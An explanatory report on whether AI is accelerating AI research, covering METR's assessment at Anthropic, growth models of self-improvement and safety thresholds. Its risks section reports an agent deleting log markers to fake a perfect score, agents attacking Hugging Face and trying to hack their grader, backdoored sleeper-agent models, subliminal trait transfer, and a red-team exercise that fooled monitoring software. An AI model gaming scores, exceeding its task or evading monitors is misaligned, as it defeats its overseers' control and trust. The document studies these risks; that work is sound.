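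The developers used early-2025 tools on code they already knew, so the trial provides little evidence about the much better agents of late 2026 or about people working on unfamiliar code. But it is a good reason to distrust self-reports, since these developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the design had become unreliable, partly because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out of the trial or held back tasks. AI probably helped these developers and tasks most, so their absence would make the measured benefit too small. Other developers ran several agents at once, which made it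 hard to measure how long each task took.

Since a controlled trial has become so difficult, most later figures come from asking people.

| Who answered | When | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's heaviest users of Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| 130 Anthropic employees, about Mythos Preview | March 2026 | Median 4 times |
| 349 technical workers in a METR survey | Early 2026 | Median 1.4 to 2 times |
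| Anthropic staff using its best internal model | October 2026 | About 12 times |

The first row comes from *wunan's shortform*, where wunan suspects that people are overestimating their gains, as they did in METR's trial. METR's *Featured Research* likewise warns that its own survey, which asked about the value of people's work, may overstate the gains. Anthropic thought the real figure for Mythos Preview was a bit below four.

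Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain as one where Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes such a gain as very unlikely. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026, based on an outsider's judgement rather than measurement.

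A twelvefold gain is even harder to believe, because a researcher would have to do 40 hours of work in three hours and twenty minutes, including reading papers and waiting for experiments. Staff may instead be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most, or counting work they would never have attempted without it.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such answers. In its February 2026 risk report, the company based its case that the risks from automated research were low partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the evidence was not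 public.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had much deeper access to Anthropic. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's 5 November report at length. The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computation used in training, and records of how efficiently the company used data and hardware. They also saw headcounts, staff surveys, and Anthropic's own analyses of its speed. They interviewed about 15 key employees and worked closely with two researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

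METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This result depends partly on models the public can't use. According to The Indian Express, METR's data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. These models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. With released models alone, thezvi writes, one could still argue this.

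The estimated speedup also depends on when one assumes the faster period began. In April, in the system card for Mythos Preview (the technical document accompanying the model), Anthropic fitted one straight line to its scores before a chosen model and another after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points, or 4.3 times, but only two months separated that model from Mythos Preview. METR's estimate, which includes about six more months of models, is close to the lower figure.

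The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the trend in the index, but METR also had to consider whether the index measures the right thing. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Team members disagreed, and the estimate reflects what most of them believed.

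### How much of it was AI?

A company can speed up because it hires more people, has better ideas or buys more chips. METR is confident that training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's change of pace, because growth in that compute did not speed up. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the speed of progress, although METR found them hard to interpret. Staff said that AI helped mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone.

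METR treated staff's self-reports of a twelvefold speedup as very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's reasons were that staff had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls, and that making individuals faster doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Based on all the evidence, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it was very uncertain. It thinks AI's contribution has grown over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. This is consistent with the Mythos Preview system card, in which Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research.

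Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, offers a different explanation in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first of these models appeared in September 2024, well within METR's comparison period, so their arrival alone can't explain a further speed-up that began a year later. But improvements that people made to reasoning training after October 2025 could explain part of it.

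The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace. If that pace has gone from 1 to 2, it would have been 1.2 without AI's contribution, so AI made progress $2/1.2$, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.1 at the high end. These figures leave out any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so the speedup compared with no AI at all would be somewhat higher.

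In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). This is compatible with METR's doubling, which includes every cause and uses an earlier period as its baseline. However, Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were starting to miss further improvements in its models.

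Anthropic's later estimates were closer to METR's. As thezvi reports, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and a later card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR said its estimate of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The three figures draw on much of the same data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

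### Reasons to doubt the doubling

METR lists several reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The company's researchers may also have contributed more than METR realised.

The index also favours tasks whose answers a program can check, and models may improve faster on those than on other work. METR's *Notes* report that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. If training improves models' test results more than it improves the usefulness of their work, the index will exaggerate progress.

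The estimate could also be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which an average over the whole year would hide. METR also found that the index had at times understated growth in real-world effects.

The result surprised many people who follow the question closely, including METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The surprise makes the finding slightly more credible, because the researchers are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for. Thezvi thinks the surprise shows instead that they had underrated what the companies were already reporting. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reads the report as evidence that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

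### What Anthropic removed

The full report ran to about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted material, but METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence could also be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

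METR doesn't accept payment for such assessments, but *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that AI companies give it model access and free usage. METR also needs their cooperation for any future investigation. Its *Updates* list a separate review, which it published the same day, of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase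 the risks METR was worried about.

That is a reasonable argument for hiding the techniques behind the speed-up. It is a less convincing argument for withholding evidence of the speed-up's size, such as how much of the work people still did, if Anthropic could publish that evidence without revealing the techniques. The company also had a commercial interest in how fast it appeared to be moving, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the following weeks. That analysis would need to include evidence about the causes of the acceleration to add much to METR's report.

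## Would self-improvement speed up, level off or stall?

Anthropic's models may have helped to double the company's pace, but that isn't enough to predict whether the pace will keep rising. Each improvement gives researchers better tools for finding the next one. It also uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain may be harder to find or need more hardware to test.

### The premise Good left out

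The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, and concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". The full argument needs five steps.

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can.
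4. Each gain in intelligence makes the next gain at least as easy. (This is the disputed premise.)
5. So the machines would go on improving without slowing down, and would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good didn't state step 4, but his conclusion depends on it. Without it, the first machine might design a slightly better one in a year, and the second might need a century to do the same. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers explicitly stated a similar premise, that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* quotes part of his version. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky likewise treats the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

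Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, attacked step 4 in a 2014 essay. He assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and calculated that an AI twice as intelligent as its whole design team could design a machine only 70% as intelligent as itself, because $\sqrt{2}$ is about 70% of 2. But this calculation leaves out that the team, with an intelligence of 1, had already designed a machine with an intelligence of 2. A designer twice as able should therefore reach $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.8, in the same time. The next machines would reach 3.4 and 3.7, with later ones approaching 4. So Naam's assumption leads to levelling off, but only after several rounds of improvement. A reply to his early essays, *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, where the answer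 depends on several numbers that nobody knows precisely.

### One formula, three outcomes

Economists usually study step 4 with a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Let $A$ be the level of software, which doubles when a developer needs half as much training computation to reach the same ability. Let $R$ be research effort. Then the growth rate of software is

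$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{-b}R^{a}$$

Here $a$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $a$ is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. The number $b$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and $c$ is a constant.

With human researchers, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does the research, better software means more research effort. In the simplest case, $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes $c\,A^{a-b}$. Growth speeds up if $a$ is greater than $b$ and slows down if $a$ is less than $b$. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{-(a-b)}$ times as long as the one before.

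| | $a-b=0.2$ | $a-b=0$ | $a-b=-0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second doubling | 0.87 years | 1 year | 1.15 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

Even when growth slows, software becomes about a thousand times better in 20 years, so self-improvement can still change a great deal without becoming explosive.

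When growth speeds up, the formula eventually gives absurd results. Infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years, so software would become infinitely good on a fixed date. The fiftieth doubling would take less than ten hours, although training a large model takes weeks. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to help produce the next one, to shrink rapidly towards zero.

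Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time stays fixed. If software improved twofold in the first month, fourfold in the second and eightfold in the third, its quality would soon be extremely high but would remain finite. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes a delay in its model, and allows for part of each gain to be lost before it reaches the researchers.

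### Are the returns to research above one?

The ratio $a/b$ gives the returns to research, or how many times software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. In the simple model, growth speeds up if the returns are above one. Researchers can estimate them from past growth. If software improves at a steady rate, $A^{-b}R^a$ must stay constant, which means that

$$\frac{a}{b} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

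*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this method, assuming that software efficiency tripled each year and that research staff and computation for experiments also roughly tripled. This gives returns of one, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down.

But the cited estimates for software progress range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, and those for staff growth from two to three times. The answer depends heavily on which estimates are used.

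| Software improvement per year | Returns if effort triples each year | Returns if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, first stage of training) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times (frontier models, first stage of training) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 times (first stage of training) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Companies publish too little about their spending to narrow this down. Research effort may also have started to grow much faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used by internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the same software progress implies lower returns.

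Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known case for high returns in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation. They argued that once AI can do all of AI research, better software might be enough to make progress accelerate without new chips. In a companion report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden put the returns between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. They thought there was about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. However, their middle estimate is barely above one, and it relies partly on years when hardware was also growing quickly, so it may count some gains from hardware as gains from software.

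The sceptics often appeal to the history of science. François Chollet, a software engineer who later created the ARC benchmark, pointed out in 2017 that science already improves itself by producing better instruments and computers for research. Yet in his account, exponentially growing effort has produced only linear progress. That description doesn't fit AI software well if the software's efficiency really has tripled every year. And in Jones's model, human researchers need growing effort to sustain steady progress whenever $b$ is above zero, so this need is compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown once machines supply the effort.

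The philosopher David Thorstad gives several reasons for doubting step 4, including that good ideas become harder to find. In a standard example, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips required about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. However, density doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times. Ideas did become harder to find, but returns were still about five doublings of density per doubling of effort, far above one.

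Thorstad has a better argument about intelligence itself. Enormous increases in computation have often produced only steady gains in performance. Chess programs, for example, gain roughly the same number of rating points each time their computation doubles. This contradicts the simple assumption that research effort grows in proportion to software. Whether the loop still speeds up depends on how much more research an AI can do after it gains a few points.

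### What if there are no more chips?

Researchers need computation to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers and no new chips would have far more ideas than it could test.

Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity formula. Let $L$ be research labour and $E$ the computation for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. If the two matter equally at first, research effort is

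$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily labour can replace computation. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, they are poor substitutes and $\rho$ is −1. With computation fixed at 1, the formula then simplifies to $R = 2/(1+1/L)$, so $R$ stays below 2 however large $L$ becomes.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
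|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $R = \sqrt{L \times E}$, and adding labour always increases $R$, though by less and less. When $\sigma$ is below 1, there is always a ceiling on how far labour alone can raise $R$, but it can be quite high.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in 2025, using data on staff and computation at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Two versions of their model gave incompatible answers. In the basic version, the elasticity was about 2.6, so labour could easily replace computation. In the other, it was about zero, so extra labour would be almost worthless without extra computation.

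The basic version counts a company's total computation, while the other counts how many experiments the company could run at the size of the leading models. If a company gets ten times as much computation, but its largest models also take ten times as much to train, it has ten times the computation for small experiments but can run no more full-sized ones than before. Which version is right depends on how often researchers need full-sized tests, and that can't be determined from the data.

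Davidson and others respond to the bottleneck argument by saying that better researchers would need less computation for each discovery. Such researchers could find bugs before a run starts, learn more from small models, and stop failing experiments early. That is plausible, but small experiments can mislead. Learned optimisers, for example, beat Adam on small networks and then failed on large ones. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, still call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

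### Algorithms that need scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found another way hardware could limit progress. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. When Gundlach's team tested the main innovations on small models and used published estimates for others, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from improvements that become more valuable with scale, above all the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

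Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with a deliberately extreme formula for capability, where $T$ is training computation:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If $A$ and $T$ are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising only $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing, because the company lacks the computation to use the better algorithm. If it also raises $T$ to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000. If capability works this way, AI researchers could produce better algorithms that remain useless until someone builds more data centres.

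Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level, a low and fixed level of ability, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 each year. They also point out that companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. If hardware stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on less hardware, though nobody knows how many there are to find.

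### Running out of easy gains

AI may also be good at finding only some kinds of improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, after which adding more robots doesn't help.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speed-run in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *metr introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models then had up to $10,000 each to improve on a record that was already highly optimised. Cunningham and colleagues report that the models found some gains cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The plateau may have moved since then. In Prime Intellect's later test, which began from an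 easier starting point, Claude Fable 5 was still finding improvements well after its first day.

If AI improves only part of the process, growth can also speed up for a while and then stop. By Amdahl's formula, if two parts of training each use half the computation, reducing one to zero would only double overall efficiency. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, a kernel that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" rather than one smooth acceleration. They think AI will help most where a program can easily check the result, and less with designing new architectures.

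In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that many useful skills can be learned only through practice in the real world, where mistakes can have serious consequences and organisations change slowly. A company can't make a self-driving car reliable through simulation alone, for example. This is a good reason to doubt that faster software research would transform the whole economy at the same speed. It is a weaker objection to self-improvement itself, because AI research happens mostly on computers and its experiments don't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to adopt anything.

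Cunningham and colleagues allow for both possibilities by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own, but their progress might still affect the broad ones later. For instance, an AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method for learning from far fewer examples.

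### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while human labour, hardware and other outside inputs stay fixed. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and their condition is

$$r \times p \times q > 1$$

Here $r$ is the returns to research, and $p$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index. The third number, $q$, links the index to software and is about 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If $r$ is 1, $p$ has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so each extra point must raise research effort by about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

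They estimated the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI had no effect on researchers' productivity in February 2025 and a fourfold effect by 2026, the figure Anthropic's staff had reported for Mythos Preview. A fourfold rise over 16 points is a factor of $4^{1/16}$ per point, or about 9%, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

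The 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and labour is only one part of research effort. If labour and computation matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, four times the labour only doubles the effort, and the gain falls to about 4% per point.

The 15% is much less certain. With returns of 2, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. The 4% estimate would exceed the threshold only if returns were above about 3.5. The conclusion seems reasonable for the past two years as a whole, but it depends heavily on numbers that nobody outside the companies can measure well. A two-year average can also hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing.

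Their calculation leaves out a slower loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips, which help to produce better models. The extended model adds the strengths of the loops together. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the revenue loop 0.5, neither would reach the threshold of 1 alone, but together they would pass it. The revenue loop requires factories, power stations and data centres, which take time to build and which people can block. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

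### Forecasts before the doubling

David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight AI researchers in 2024. They mostly expected automation to begin with coding and debugging, but disagreed about how soon. In a small study by METR in August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (software efficiency multiplied by training computation) would triple by 2029. The typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

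The most detailed forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. One version of their timeline model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. The blogger titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of how capable today's models are. The forecasters argued that an AI able to do month-long tasks already has most of the skills it needs for year-long ones, which is a reason to expect some speed-up but doesn't establish the figure of 10%. thezvi puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario, so the forecast has not been too fast on this point so far.

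Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers also argued in a September 2026 paper that an intelligence explosion should be taken seriously. Their reputations are a reason to examine the argument carefully but can't replace the missing data on returns and substitution.

### What a doubled pace implies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes the doubled pace mostly to AI. This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues, because Anthropic was still hiring and buying chips, and because a loop that isn't self-sustaining can still raise the pace for a while. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, and AI quadruples research effort once. The growth rate doubles at first, but ideas become harder to find as software improves. By the time software is four times as good, growth is back at its old rate, unless effort has risen again.

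Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates from the doubling how much AI must be helping researchers. Training computation did not start growing faster, so the speed-up had to come from software. If software and hardware had contributed equally before, software would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of two to three times. She assumes that labour and experimental computation are about equally important and have an elasticity of 1, so researchers would need the square of that increase, or four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, she suggests that the labour multiple today may be about ten.

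Cotra's figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the agreement is weak support because METR put little trust in those reports and her figure depends on her assumptions. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation were 0.5 and the two had equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort, so labour alone could not have made software improve three times as fast. Labour and computation are therefore probably better substitutes than that, unless AI contributed less than METR believes.

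Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But compounding requires Good's fourth step, which one year of faster progress can't establish. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, but a limit may be hard to notice while progress is still far below it. With an elasticity of 0.8, for example, ten times the labour would still bring a large gain, even though the gain can't exceed a factor of 16.

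The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, the narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues expect to accelerate first. According to McCandlish's statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

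The companies could measure the bottleneck much more directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computation, then comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

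## Risks of AI that builds AI, and the limits set on it

When Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, he called research on them more dangerous than building AI by hand, but still urged people to do more of that research. His largest concern was that such an algorithm is by definition an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something more intelligent than people. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand. But he also thought someone might combine the right ingredients with enough computation and find out only afterwards that it had worked.

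Clune also worried that an outer loop modelled on evolution might favour deception or violence because they help agents survive in a competitive simulated world. A researcher could set up such incentives without noticing, and some organisations would be tempted to use that kind of competition if it looked like the faster route. He expected the result to be a very large black box, since people who build a machine piece by piece know more about what each piece does. However, he conceded that ordinary neural networks were already so hard to understand that the difference might not matter. He also thought that complex enough agents might feel pain, which nobody yet has an accepted way to detect.

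He gave three reasons for publishing anyway. He argued that technology has mostly done more good than harm, though he allowed that this one could be an exception. He also thought society can prepare better if it knows the risks. Finally, he found it hard to imagine that people wouldn't take this path if it is the fastest one to general AI. That last reason supports warning people about the path more than recruiting them to work on it, because reaching general AI sooner leaves less time for the safety research he called essential.

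Seven years later, there is plenty of evidence that searches find strategies nobody intended, and some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. The overnight jump hasn't happened. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a report from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that no system a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Much of the evidence of danger comes from language models, whose architecture and training people designed, so the dangers are less specific to AI-GAs than Clune expected.

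### When the score is wrong

A search keeps whatever raises its score, including tricks. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got a perfect score by deleting the log markers, without fixing anything. Such a flaw matters more in an outer loop than in ordinary training because every model later trained with the winning design can inherit it.

The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the grader that scored them. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he says that similar, less severe incidents happened at his own company.

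Grading agents on hidden data helps keep them from gaming their scores, but it catches only the faults that the hidden test measures. AIDE² graded its agents this way, and its final agent gamed scores less often than its first.

### Designs that nobody understands

Even DiscoRL's inventors only partly understand the learning rule it found. Other discovered rules are much easier to inspect. Lion's rule can be written in two lines, Lu and colleagues turned a learned network into a short formula, and language models write their proposals as code that engineers can read, test and simplify. This readability is a good answer to Clune's worry about black boxes, at least for the rules themselves.

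Engineers can read a training rule and know exactly what it computes, as they do with the optimizer Adam, but nobody can work out from the rule how a language model trained with it will behave. Reading the code can reveal a deleted safety check, but not a bad habit that a model picked up from its data.

The amount of code is also a problem. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a filing for its share sale that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of the work.

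### Flaws that pass to the next model

If one model writes training data for the next, it could pass on its faults through that data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a language model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the numbers came from a model that had learned to give harmful answers, a copy trained on them sometimes gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

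A model with two weights, both starting at 0, shows how this can happen. The numbers it outputs depend on the sum of the weights, while its preference for owls depends only on the second weight. The teacher's weights are 1 and 2, so their sum is 3. A student that starts with both weights at 0 and is trained by gradient descent to match that sum raises both weights equally, to 1.5 each. Because its second weight has risen, the student now has a preference for owls, although it trained only on numbers.

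The effect requires the two models to share a starting point, and in the experiments it mostly failed to appear when they didn't. A company that trains each generation from new random weights is therefore largely safe from it, but would still be exposed to harmful content that filters miss and to errors in training code that an earlier model wrote.

It would be more worrying if a model passed a hidden aim to its successor. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This shows that a hidden aim can survive such training, but not that one would arise by itself, because the researchers had put it there deliberately. Nobody appears to have caught a model passing an aim to its successor during real development.

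### Less time to test

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the danger that if each model helps build the next one sooner, developers will have less time to check each model before its successor arrives. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and tests each one for a month. If the interval shrinks to two months, the same tests take up half of it, and competition gives the company a reason to shorten them.

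Model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Anthropic said in its first filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner found that the company added a week later that this had already happened.

Automation can also speed up safety research. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers found training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, and faster agents could also write more tests. But it matters which kind of work speeds up more. Agents do best where a program can score the result, which suits much capabilities work but only part of safety work. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that people can keep control by using well-behaved AIs to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. But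 thezvi points out in *Being Against Handoverism* that even this plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

### Agents with an insider's access

A research agent needs access to a company's code, data and models to do its job. Sarma and colleagues compare this to an insider's access, and warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future systems. The agent could do the same if its own aims were bad.

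METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's defences in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concludes that current models, whose notes companies can read, would find it very hard to do the same undetected. That protection would weaken if later models could plan an attack without writing the plan down.

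### Three companies, three thresholds

Companies' safety policies now include thresholds for automated research. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow such a policy, but lets them choose the thresholds. Companies often revise these policies. The table uses OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, and the Anthropic policy that Zinner describes.

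| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
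| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security and a review of the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still stronger security, and a review that also covers large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic | AI can replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or two years of progress take one, with AI plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration likely | Plans for closer monitoring, better security and more alignment testing |

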